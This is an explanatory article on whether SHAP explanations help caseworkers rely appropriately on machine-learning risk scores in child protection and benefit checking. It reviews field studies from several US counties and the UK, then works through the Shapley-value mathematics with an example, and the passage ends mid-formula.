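# Using SHAP explanations to build trust in machine-learning risk scores used by social agencies

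## Risk scores in social agencies and the case for explaining them

A risk score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a person or case to show how likely a later event is, such as a child's removal from home. Social agencies have limited staff time and use these scores to help decide which reports of child abuse most need investigating, which jobseekers most need help, and which benefit claims are most worth checking. The score usually goes to a caseworker, who makes or recommends the decision and may have little idea where the number came from. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a method that splits a score into contributions from each piece of information the model used. Researchers and developers often propose it as a way to get caseworkers, managers and the public to trust the score, but it could also make them more confident without making them better at telling a good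 score from a bad one.

### How an agency gets a score

In American child protection, the software is usually called a "predictive risk model". Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, describe these models as tools that find statistical patterns in old administrative records and use them to forecast an outcome, almost always an unwanted one, for one person.

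Developers build risk scores in much the same way everywhere. They gather old cases whose later course the agency knows, and choose an outcome that appears in the records. They then train a model on factors, which are pieces of information such as age or the number of earlier referrals. Researchers call these features. Training adjusts the model's weights or rules until its output for the old cases comes as close as possible to what happened. When a new case arrives, the software looks up the same factors, runs them through the trained model and shows the result on a screen.

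An employment service might want to know, on the day someone registers, whether that person is likely to be out of work a year later. It can use records of past registrations. The factors might be age, schooling, last occupation and earlier spells of unemployment, and the outcome is whether the person was still registered after twelve months. A counselor who sees a high score can offer a training place early. A benefit agency can do the same with claims its staff have already checked, where the outcome is whether the check found a mistake.

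In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) draw on their experience of more than a hundred public-policy projects and illustrate their ideas with one common kind, the early warning system, which identifies the people most at risk of a bad outcome so that staff can step in. They point out that staff in public policy can generally act on only a limited number of cases. For example, one mental health team could reach 200 people at a time, and one group of housing inspectors could visit about 300 buildings a month. Such an agency cares more about who is at the top of the list than about accuracy across the whole population, and many of the people at the top may still be there wrongly.

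The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of model. Developers can train a model only on recorded events, which stand in for what the agency cares about. For example, a model might predict whether a child will be removed from home, which a court decides after an agency investigates. Removal is related to danger, but some children in danger stay at home. An explanation of a removal score can therefore show only what affected the predicted chance of removal, not how much danger the child is in.

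### Two child-protection tools

The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used since 2016. The screeners take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate or dismiss each one, making more than 80 decisions a day. According to an April 2024 account by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, developers built the first model from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, with 800 factors available for each. That version predicted both further referrals and removals from home. The county later dropped the referral prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now predicts only the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

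A screener first checks the details of the report with the person who made it and against official records, then adds anyone else in the household. The software matches the names to the county's data warehouse and produces a score from 1 to 20. At the extremes, the screener sees a label instead of the number. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the label is "high-risk protocol" and the default decision is to investigate. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the default is to dismiss. Intake supervisors can override either default, and the county reports that they regularly do. If an investigation opens, the investigator never sees the score.

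The county justifies the risk score by pointing to how screeners made decisions before it was introduced. Screeners could look up a family's records but had no quick way to make sense of them. They investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. This comparison depends on how accurately risk was measured, and the measure was presumably the model itself.

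Douglas County, Colorado, worked with the Centre for Social Data Analytics at the Auckland University of Technology on a similar tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide. Small teams of the county's caseworkers read each incoming report together and either screen it out or assign it for investigation. Eiermann and colleagues report that developers trained the model on child-welfare and benefit-eligibility records from the Denver area, excluding parents' criminal records and data from Douglas County itself. The model is a lasso regression on 460 factors. A regression gives each factor a weight and adds up the weighted factors. The lasso variant also penalizes the total size of the weights, so factors that add little to the prediction tend to get a weight of exactly zero.

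The Douglas County tool also scores the risk of removal within two years from 1 to 20, but its screen shows more than Allegheny's label does. A dial marks the score, and a chart beside it gives the predicted removal rate for each score. When the researchers collected their data, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, and children with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance. The scores rank children by risk, so a 20 does not mean twice the risk of a 10. Even with a score of 20, about two in three children would stay at home over the following two years.

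The Douglas County screen shows a caseworker that a child scores 17, but not whether the score comes from earlier referrals, the parents' benefit history or something else. The case for explaining scores draws heavily on experience in Allegheny, where screeners told interviewers that they did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists this among the things that undermined their trust in the tool.

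### Choosing benefit claims to check

Benefit agencies score claims rather than families, and the sums involved are large. Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions overpaid 8.5 percent of its Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, or about £6.7 billion. Fraud accounted for 6.8 percentage points of that rate. One of the department's remedies is the Targeted Case Review, which checks whether claimants are receiving the right amount. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a case at risk of being incorrect may involve fraud, a mistaken overpayment or an underpayment.

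IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the department is now testing a model to pick the claims for these reviews. The department says that staff will make all the decisions, but researchers have warned that the selection could disadvantage some claimants. Four weeks earlier, the department had told an MP that it does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, since a review checks accuracy and any fraud inquiry would depend on a decision by staff, though this distinction may not reassure a claimant whose review ends in a fraud inquiry. The MP had also asked how many referrals staff upheld and how the rates differed between protected groups, but the answer gave no figures for either.

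More is public about an older model, which the department has used since 2021 on requests for Universal Credit advances, the early payments available to new claimants. In 2024–25 it paid 1.4 million of these, worth £0.8 billion. The model flags high-risk requests, and an employee then reviews the evidence and approves or declines each one. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model is around three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. It also reports that the model was more likely to flag people who were not UK nationals, but staff were no more likely to reject their requests once flagged. For some age groups, the model flagged more requests than in the comparison group of 35 to 44, and a smaller share of those flags proved correct. The department said it would retrain the model.

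The employee who handles a flagged request does not see a risk rating or learn that the model flagged it. Ordinary control cases are mixed in with the flagged ones, and the department considers this concealment a safeguard against human bias. SHAP displays rest on nearly the opposite reasoning. If seeing "high risk" makes a caseworker more likely to find risk, seeing four reasons for the rating may strengthen that effect. In an arrangement like this one, SHAP could still help developers trace which factors drive the excess flags for certain groups, but showing the explanations to caseworkers would defeat the purpose of hiding the rating.

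Concealing details of these tools from staff leaves open what the public should know about them. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, on the need for departments to be open about such tools: "without the public's trust, government is doomed to fail in this area".

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

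Clifton-Brown's remark, like much of the writing on explanation, presents trust as the goal. But trust is an attitude, and people can trust a bad score as easily as a good one. A score's trustworthiness depends on how often it is right, for which groups, and whether it predicts the outcome the agency ought to care about. Reliance is what a caseworker does with the score. Appropriate reliance means following the score when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

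An example from Amarasinghe and colleagues shows why more trust in a model does not always lead to better decisions. Suppose 5 percent of all homes contain lead hazards, compared with 30 percent of the homes a model flags. An inspector with time for 100 visits would find about 5 hazards by choosing homes at random and about 30 by following the model. The model is useful, but it is still wrong about 70 of the 100 homes. An inspector who trusts it completely will find about 30 hazards. To find more, the inspector has to recognise some of those 70 homes and visit others instead, and extra trust does not help with that.

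Appropriate reliance is also hard to measure. If a model gives a child a 35 percent chance of removal and the child stays at home, that one case does not show that the forecast was wrong. The outcome may take two years to appear, and the agency's decision to investigate can change it. Asking caseworkers whether they trust the tool is much easier, but high ratings may reflect either a good tool or false confidence, meaning trust in a score, or in one's own understanding of it, that goes beyond what the evidence warrants.

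### What explanations are for

A local explanation accounts for one score, which is what a screener needs when deciding about one family. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases, which matters more to a director deciding whether to adopt it. SHAP values are local, but analysts often average their absolute values over many cases to rank the factors for the model as a whole.

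Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple enough that people can read its rules or weights directly. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, such as SHAP, applied after the model is built. Post-hoc explanations can differ in fidelity, meaning how closely they match what the model computes. The Douglas County model is only partly interpretable. It is a regression, so people can read its weights, but a caseworker could not take in a list drawn from 460 factors during a meeting.

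Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that researchers too often build explanation methods for a vague goal such as transparency, without settling who will use the explanations and for what. They set out five purposes, one of which is helping developers debug a model. Their running example is a model that predicts which police officers are at risk of misconduct. If the training records include the final ruling on an incident, which comes long afterwards, the model learns from information it wouldn't have when making a real prediction, and its test results will look far too good. Developers can spot the mistake when an explanation ranks the status of the case among the strongest factors.

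Managers and regulators need to trust a model as a whole enough to adopt it, so their explanations should show which factors raise or lower scores, in terms that someone in the field would recognise. A police commander can understand a high number of past investigations, but not "positive first principal component of arrest data". Caseworkers need a different kind of trust, because they have to decide whether to act on a single prediction. A good explanation would help them catch unreliable predictions. If a score seems to rest on factors unrelated to the case, the caseworker may override it.

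These two kinds of trust require different things from an explanation. For managers, the paper stresses presenting the explanation in a way that makes trust more likely. For caseworkers, the explanation has to lower trust whenever the prediction is bad. A display that makes every score look more reasonable would help win over managers but fail caseworkers, and a satisfaction survey might not detect the difference. Amarasinghe and colleagues also note that trust can come from stable predictions, training, and involving users in building the model.

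Caseworkers might also use an explanation to choose what help to offer. A student at risk of not finishing school may be struggling with one course, facing bullying, or lacking a reliable way to get to school, and each problem needs a different response. According to the paper, however, explanations are not truly causal. A factor can raise a jobseeker's score without causing their unemployment, so changing it may not help them find work.

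The remaining purpose is recourse for the person scored, who could use an explanation to dispute wrong data or learn how to get a better result next time. The second use works only if the factors are ones the person can change, such as debt, and not fixed ones, such as age. This is a problem for child-protection scores because a parent cannot change past referrals, although the parent can still point out that a referral concerned another family.

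The hope is that SHAP alone could serve all of these purposes. Developers can apply it to almost any model. It takes the difference between one case's score and a baseline, the model's average output over some reference group, and divides it among the factors. The same numbers can go to a developer, a director, a caseworker or a parent. A short list of factors with their contributions looks like a large improvement over just a 17 on a dial.

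A SHAP explanation may be just as persuasive when the score is wrong. SHAP values depend only on the model, the baseline and the factors in the case. If a hundred children have records that match on every factor, and each has a 35 percent chance of being removed from home, they will all have the same score and the same SHAP values, but only about 35 will be removed. To tell these children apart, a caseworker needs information the model lacks, such as the caller's account of what happened that evening or the knowledge that a record is out of date. SHAP might help by showing which facts the score already includes, so that the caseworker can look for what is missing. But it might also give the caseworker a sensible-sounding reason to believe the score in all hundred cases.

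## How caseworkers use a score that comes without reasons

Proponents of adding explanations assume that caseworkers disregard scores because they cannot see the reasons behind them. Researchers have studied how caseworkers in several American counties used scores that came without reasons. These studies show why caseworkers set scores aside, and a few also tracked what happened to the children. None of them compared scores with and without reasons, so they cannot show what an explanation would add.

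### Team meetings in Douglas County

Eiermann and colleagues made the closest study of this, observing the Douglas County teams soon after the tool arrived. The county randomly assigned teams to work with or without the score and filmed 52 meetings. Eleven recordings did not save properly, and research assistants transcribed the other 41, which covered 207 reports. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report. They looked up the family's history, read the new allegation and discussed it. Teams with access to the score opened it only after this discussion, and were instructed to factor it into the final decision.

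The screen gave no reasons for the score. Caseworkers had three hours of training, which explained where the score came from and that it was not based on the current report, but some admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the model used.

When a score matched what a team had already decided, the team said something like "sounds about right" and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. Teams also paid little attention to scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. Teams had to either investigate or dismiss every report, and a middling score didn't favor either choice. They could have used the removal rates on the screen to choose a cut-off, but they only discussed the number from 1 to 20.

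Teams talked about the score most when it surprised them, and then they mostly explained why it was wrong. Often they blamed the model's reliance on history. One team dismissed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents' substance use were old and the agency had already investigated them. Teams also guessed that the model gave too much weight to particular facts. In one case the parents had been sober for two weeks, and the team attributed the high score to alcohol. Other objections concerned information the model could not have, such as whether the person making the report was going through a divorce or whether a social worker was already in touch with the family.

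Some of these objections were sound, since the model does leave out the current report. Others may have been excuses for a decision the team had already made. Readers cannot tell the two apart from the transcripts, because they do not show what later happened to the children.

The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. In one, a team was ready to dismiss an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker argued that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had decided to dismiss an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. The score was 20, and a caseworker said "I don't feel comfortable" with the decision. The team then asked the colleagues handling the open report to combine the two reports.

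Across the transcripts, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between a report's score and the team's decision to investigate, and no principled resistance to the tool. Caseworkers followed the procedure, opened the score and usually kept the decision they had already reached. The transcripts come from one county in the early months of a new tool, and the caseworkers knew they were on camera.

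### Whether the score changed decisions and outcomes

The transcripts came from a larger randomized trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) reported in *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and treated low-risk cases much as before. Grimon and Mills (2025) report in *Better Together?* that an earlier version of the trial also found slightly shorter discussions. They add that the trial could not detect effects on the children, partly because of the pandemic and partly because the county assigned access to the score by team and day, so a family that came up twice could fall into both groups.

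The most encouraging evidence that a score can help without reasons comes from a trial Grimon and Mills ran in another large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have their scores available to the screening team or hidden from it. Caseworkers knew what information the model used and what it predicted, but nobody told them why a particular score was high or low. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the model, as well as the Allegheny and Douglas County tools. Vaithianathan also co-leads the research program that includes the trial.

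The researchers followed the children through hospital records and combined six kinds of visit that can point to abuse or neglect into one index of harm. Children whose teams could see the score had an average index 0.05 standard deviations lower, a small difference relative to the usual spread between children. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance a little under 5 percent of the time. Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though on its own that result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial found no clear change in later removals or repeat reports.

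Teams with the score investigated about as many children as teams without it, and they were no more likely to investigate the children with high scores, so following the score does not explain these results. Instead, they seem to have become better at choosing among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 percent when it did not. In meeting notes, teams with the score more often used words such as "new" and "prior", which suggests that they were comparing the current allegation with the family's past. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes mentioned uncertainty.

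In both Colorado counties, the score was almost unrelated to whether a team investigated. A manager who looked only at how often teams agreed with the score would conclude that they were ignoring it, and might order SHAP charts to persuade them to use it. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, that conclusion would have been wrong, because the tool was apparently working. Their simulations also suggest that making teams follow the score more closely would have gained little.

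Nobody could measure the Douglas County score's effect on children, so it is unclear whether it helped in the same hidden way. Teams there opened the score after they had reached a view, whereas the other county's teams saw it after hearing the allegation but before deliberating. People who have already made up their minds may prefer to defend their decision, so showing the score earlier might help more than adding reasons to it, although neither study tested this.

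Staff sometimes follow a score more directly. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report a randomized trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score along with the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

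Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) offer weaker evidence in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. They used a technical quirk in a large western county, where the software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The screen showed a number, a color from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high", but no reasons. The data include about 130,000 records, each pairing a child with a report, but the main estimates use only 6,845 of them. In the analysis with the most statistical controls, using the tool was associated with a drop of about 9 percentage points in investigations of low- and medium-risk reports, and no clear change for high-risk ones. The effect faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more often.

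One reason for caution is that Vaithianathan develops such tools. The paper's accounts of its method and results also conflict. The abstract describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed once the tool arrived, but according to the discussion of limitations, unreliable time stamps made that comparison impossible. Without it, the result could reflect other differences between mornings and afternoons. One passage attributes the overall effect to more investigations of low-risk reports, rather than fewer. Before any adjustment, morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, with the same average score.

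Haim and Vaithianathan also checked whether the colors themselves affected decisions. Investigations rose at the point where the display changed from orange to red, even though cases just above and below that point had almost the same predicted risk. There was no such rise at the other color changes, so this one could be due to chance. But if a color alone can change decisions, a chart of reasons might too, without helping anyone tell whether the score is right.

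### Overriding the score in Allegheny County

The clearest sign that caseworkers want reasons comes from Allegheny County, where *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) studied how screeners worked with the tool. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), screeners had little information about how the tool worked and thought it unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways. They made a shared game of learning more about it. Douglas County teams made a game of guessing their scores. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to "stick with 8".

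Guessing like this is a slow way to learn about a model with hundreds of factors, and it can leave caseworkers confident in a wrong theory. SHAP would at least let them check their guesses against figures for how much each factor contributed to the score.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened when Allegheny staff overrode the score. It compares the county's decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical rule that would investigate every child who scored 15 or more. The rule would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the actual decisions with the score in view, the gap was 9 points.

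Before the county introduced the tool, the gap was 11.3 points. The fall to 9 is not good evidence that the tool narrowed the gap, because the county introduced it everywhere at once and other policies changed around the same time. The comparison with the rule is more useful, because it shows that the gap would have been more than twice as large if explanations had persuaded staff to follow the score every time.

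A smaller gap is not necessarily better, because one group of children may face more danger than the other. The rule would also have been slightly more accurate than the staff, at 51.0 percent against 46.5 percent, when judged by the outcomes the tool was built to predict. But the staff were not trying to predict those outcomes, so this comparison does not show which was better at protecting children.

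There is also some evidence that screeners can catch bad scores without an explanation. For well over a year after the tool's launch, a technical fault gave some Allegheny families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines decisions made with these faulty scores. According to Cheng and colleagues, the study suggests that staff used their discretion to counteract the errors. This is close to appropriate reliance. The screeners had the caller's account and the family's records, but no list of the factors behind the score.

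Experience seems to affect how much weight a screener gives the score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less-experienced screeners made decisions closer to the scores than colleagues who had done the job before the tool existed. Newer staff have less experience to judge a score against, so a persuasive explanation might influence them most.

### What an explanation could and could not change

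Some distrust of scores comes from misunderstanding, which SHAP might help correct. Douglas County teams expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. In Allegheny, nine of the 13 staff interviewed by Cheng and colleagues believed that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services. One caseworker thought that being on welfare raised a family's score. According to county documents, 45 percent of families on benefits scored lower than similar families without them. SHAP values could show whether benefits raised or lowered a given family's score. But one supervisor noted that other records that often go along with welfare could still raise it.

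Correcting such mistakes may not require SHAP. Grimon and Mills think the caseworkers in their study used the score well partly because they understood what went into it, even though they never saw reasons for individual scores. A one-page list of the model's inputs could have cleared up the Douglas County mistake about criminal records, if caseworkers had read it.

An explanation cannot supply context that the model lacks. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener review a family with a long record of earlier reports and mental health services. The screener expected a high score, and the tool gave a 20. But the child was already in juvenile detention, so the screener saw no use in investigating and wanted to dismiss the report. A SHAP chart would probably have pointed to the long record, which the screener already knew about.

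The law can also override a score, however well the caseworker understands it. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a team must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record. If the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, the team should not investigate, whatever the family's history.

Many caseworkers also have a different idea of risk from the one built into the model. Some Allegheny staff told Cheng and colleagues that the chance of removal within two years had little to do with the decision they had to make. They wanted to know whether the child was safe now, and asked callers about food in the fridge and sheets on the beds, for example. One caseworker pointed out that the agency's involvement itself raises the chance of removal, because only the agency can remove a child. A SHAP chart would explain a prediction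 that these caseworkers did not find useful. To win them over, the county would need to predict something closer to immediate harm, or convince them that removal is a reasonable stand-in for it.

Managers can also change how closely staff follow a score without changing what anyone understands about it. Under the first version of the Allegheny tool, supervisors had to document their reasons for dismissing a case above the top threshold. They still dismissed cases for 21 percent of the children concerned. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its dismissal "because of the score". Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies consider making investigation the default for high scores and asking teams to justify any exception. Such a rule would probably increase agreement with the score, if only because overrides would take more work. An agency that introduced SHAP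 charts at the same time could easily attribute the increase to the explanations instead.

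## How SHAP divides a risk score among its factors

The numbers on a SHAP chart come from a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. Shapley gave the example of a market for gloves in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967). Suppose one trader has a left glove and two others have a right glove each. A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. If the traders enter a room one at a time, each trader's share is the amount their arrival adds, averaged over all six possible orders. The owner of the left glove adds a dollar except when arriving first, so their share is two thirds of a dollar. The owner of a right glove adds a dollar only when arriving second, right after the owner of the left glove. That happens in one order out of six, so each gets a sixth of a dollar.

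Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied this rule to models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and called the method SHAP. Factors take the place of traders, and the gain to divide is the difference between one case's prediction and the baseline. Others had already divided predictions this way, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Lundberg and Lee added a proof that, among explanations consisting of a baseline plus one number per factor, only one has three properties they considered desirable.

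Lundberg and Lee also wrote that interpreting a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust". Their proof does not support that claim, because it covers only how to divide a prediction among its factors.

### The formula

The SHAP value of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all the factors and $M$ is the number of factors in it. $S$ is any group of factors that leaves out $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is the number of factors in $S$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when the factors in $S$ have this case's values and the others vary as they do in the reference group. The square bracket is the amount that factor $i$ adds once the factors in $S$ are fixed. This amount is weighted by the fraction, which is the share of all possible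 orders of the factors in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so $3!$ is $3 \times 2 \times 1$, and $0!$ is 1. The large sigma means the sum of the weighted amounts over every group $S$.

Lundberg and Lee's three properties are:

- **Local accuracy:** the baseline and the SHAP values add up exactly to the model's prediction for the case.
- **Missingness:** a factor that is missing from the case gets a share of zero.
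- **Consistency:** if developers change the model so that a factor adds at least as much as before, whatever the other factors are, its share does not fall.

The proof takes the average predictions $v(S)$ as given, but developers have to choose how to calculate them. Different choices can produce different SHAP values that all have the same three properties.

### A worked case

In this example with invented figures, a model predicts a child's chance of removal from home using three factors: whether the family has an earlier referral (A), has an infant in the household (B), and receives public benefits (C). For a family with all three, the model predicts 34 percent. The baseline is 10 percent, so SHAP divides the remaining 24 percentage points among the factors.

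| Factors fixed at this family's values | Average prediction (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A | 18 |
| B | 16 |
| C | 12 |
| A and B | 30 |
| A and C | 20 |
| B and C | 18 |
| A, B and C | 34 |

The formula has four terms for the earlier referral (A), one for each group of factors that leaves it out. A comes first in two of the six possible orders and last in another two, so the terms for those two positions each have a weight of 1/3. It comes second after B in one order and second after C in another, so those two terms each have a weight of 1/6.

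| Factors already fixed | Average without A | Average with A | A adds | Weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 8 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| B | 16 | 30 | 14 | 1/6 | 2.33 |
| C | 12 | 20 | 8 | 1/6 | 1.33 |
| B and C | 18 | 34 | 16 | 1/3 | 5.33 |

Apart from rounding, the last column adds up to 11.67 points, the SHAP value of the earlier referral.

The infant adds 6 points when nothing else is fixed, 12 after A, 6 after C and 14 after both. With the same weights, its share is 6/3 + 12/6 + 6/6 + 14/3, or about 9.67 points. Public benefits add 2, 2, 2 and 4 points, so their share is 2/3 + 2/6 + 2/6 + 4/3, or about 2.67 points. As fractions, the three shares are 70/6, 58/6 and 16/6, which add up to exactly 24.

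The weights are needed for the factors' points to add up to the correct total. Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative, the Banzhaf value, which counts every group of factors equally. Here it would give 11.5, 9.5 and 2.5 points, leaving half a point of the prediction unexplained.

### Where the joint effect goes

On their own, the earlier referral adds 8 points and the infant adds 6. If the two effects were additive, fixing both factors would raise the average from 10 to 24 percent, but it rises to 30. The extra 6 points come from the combination, which statisticians call an interaction. The separate effects of all three factors and these 6 points would bring the prediction to 32 percent. A smaller interaction among all three adds another 2 points, for a prediction of 34 percent.

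SHAP splits each extra amount equally among the factors involved. The earlier referral gets its own 8 points, half of the 6 it shares with the infant, and a third of the 2 shared by all three factors, which again comes to 11.67. The infant gets 6 + 3 + 0.67 = 9.67, and benefits get 2 + 0.67 = 2.67.

This breakdown also shows why Shapley's rule is the only one that meets his conditions, which differ from Lundberg and Lee's but lead to the same formula. Sarpong and Commey explain that any table of average predictions can be broken into pieces like these. One piece is worth 6 points when A and B are both present. Benefits make no difference to it, so they get nothing. A and B are interchangeable, so they must get equal shares, and the shares must add up to 6 points, which gives them 3 points each. The remaining condition is that each factor's shares of the separate pieces add up to its share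 of the whole, which determines the shares for any table.

The equal split is a convention about fairness, and nothing in the records shows that the referral and the infant were equally responsible for the extra 6 points. People seem to find the convention natural. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues compared several methods with the explanations people agreed on in 12 scenarios built on simple models, and the methods that used Shapley values matched in all 12. But a caseworker who sees only three SHAP values would not learn that an earlier referral matters more when there is an infant in the home, which may be the most useful thing to know about the case.

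Lundberg and colleagues introduced SHAP interaction values to show such effects in a grid with a row and a column for each factor. In the worked case, the row for the earlier referral would have 7.67 points for the referral itself, 3.5 for its combination with the infant and 0.5 for its combination with benefits, which again sum to 11.67. The referral's own effect is 7.67 rather than 8 because the grid has no cell for a three-way effect, so the method spreads that effect over the other cells. For the 460 factors in the Douglas County model, the grid would have more than 200,000 cells, making it more useful to a developer than to a team with 12 minutes per report.

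Interactions are also the reason for averaging over orders. The next table adds the factors one at a time in each possible order.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 11.67 | 9.67 | 2.67 |

Every row sums to 24, so an explanation that used a single order would look just as complete. But the order changes the main reason for the high prediction, from the infant in the first row to the earlier referral in the third. An older shortcut, the Saabas method, uses only the order in which a decision tree checks the factors. Lundberg and colleagues found that it gives too little credit to factors near the top of the tree. It can even reduce a factor's share when the model changes to rely clearly more on that factor.

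### Filling in the missing factors

A model needs a value for every factor, so to calculate a score without the infant, the software fills in values from reference cases. To get the 18 percent in the worked case, it might take 100 past families and change each one's referral entry to match this family's. It would leave the other two entries alone, run the model on all 100 and average the results. With no entries changed, the average is the baseline of 10 percent. The documentation for the SHAP software recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen reference cases. A different reference group would give a different baseline and different shares.

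This procedure draws the missing factors independently of the known ones. It takes the infant and benefits entries together from one real family, without checking whether they fit with the referral entry. If the model also used school absences, the software could score an infant as having a teenager's 40 absences.

The alternative is to draw values for the missing factors based on the known ones. To find the average with only A fixed, the software would use only reference families that also had an earlier referral. This keeps the combinations realistic, but fixing one factor now changes the likely values of the others, which affects how SHAP divides the credit among the factors.

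*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how the method of drawing missing factors changes the result, using a model that has two factors but uses only the first. A risk score of this kind might predict 100 percent for any family with an earlier referral and 0 percent for any other, without using benefits. Suppose half of the reference families have both a referral and benefits, and half have neither. The baseline is 50 percent, so a family with both has 50 points to divide. If the software draws the missing factor independently of the known one, the referral gets all 50. If it draws the missing factor given the known one, knowing only that a family receives benefits raises the average prediction to 100 percent, because every such family also has a referral. The referral and benefits then get 25 points each.

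Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by drawing the unknown factors given the known ones, but used independent drawing as a shortcut because the averages are hard to calculate otherwise. Janzing and colleagues argue that the shortcut is the correct definition. They think an explanation should describe how the output changes when someone edits an entry in the computer, regardless of what caused what in the family's life. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, see a use for both. Independent drawing identifies the entries the model uses, which helps with debugging. Drawing given the known factors can reveal that a model depends on membership of a protected group through other factors correlated with it.

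Independent drawing seems better for a caseworker. With the other approach, a chart could show a positive share for benefits even if the model did not use them, which would seem to confirm the Allegheny caseworker's belief about welfare. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination might want that chart.

Drawing values for the unknown factors based on the known ones is also difficult in practice. As Chen and colleagues point out, very few people in any data set are exactly 5.879 feet tall, and matches are even rarer when many factors are fixed at once. Developers have to accept near matches or train another model to estimate the averages, and the quality of those estimates is hard to check.

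A developer can also make this choice by accident. In the current SHAP software for tree models, the default setting draws independently if the developer supplies reference cases. If the developer supplies none, the software uses the number of training cases that went down each branch of the trees, which approximates drawing given the known factors. Two developers could therefore get different SHAP values for the same family from the same model if only one of them supplied the optional reference cases.

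### Calculating the values

With three factors, the formula needs eight average predictions. That number doubles with each extra factor, so it exceeds a million with 20 factors and has 139 digits with 460. Each average also requires running the model on every reference case, so nobody can apply the formula directly to most models in social agencies.

For a linear model, there is no need to. Its prediction is a weighted sum, so a factor adds the same amount in every order. With independent drawing, the SHAP value is

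$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

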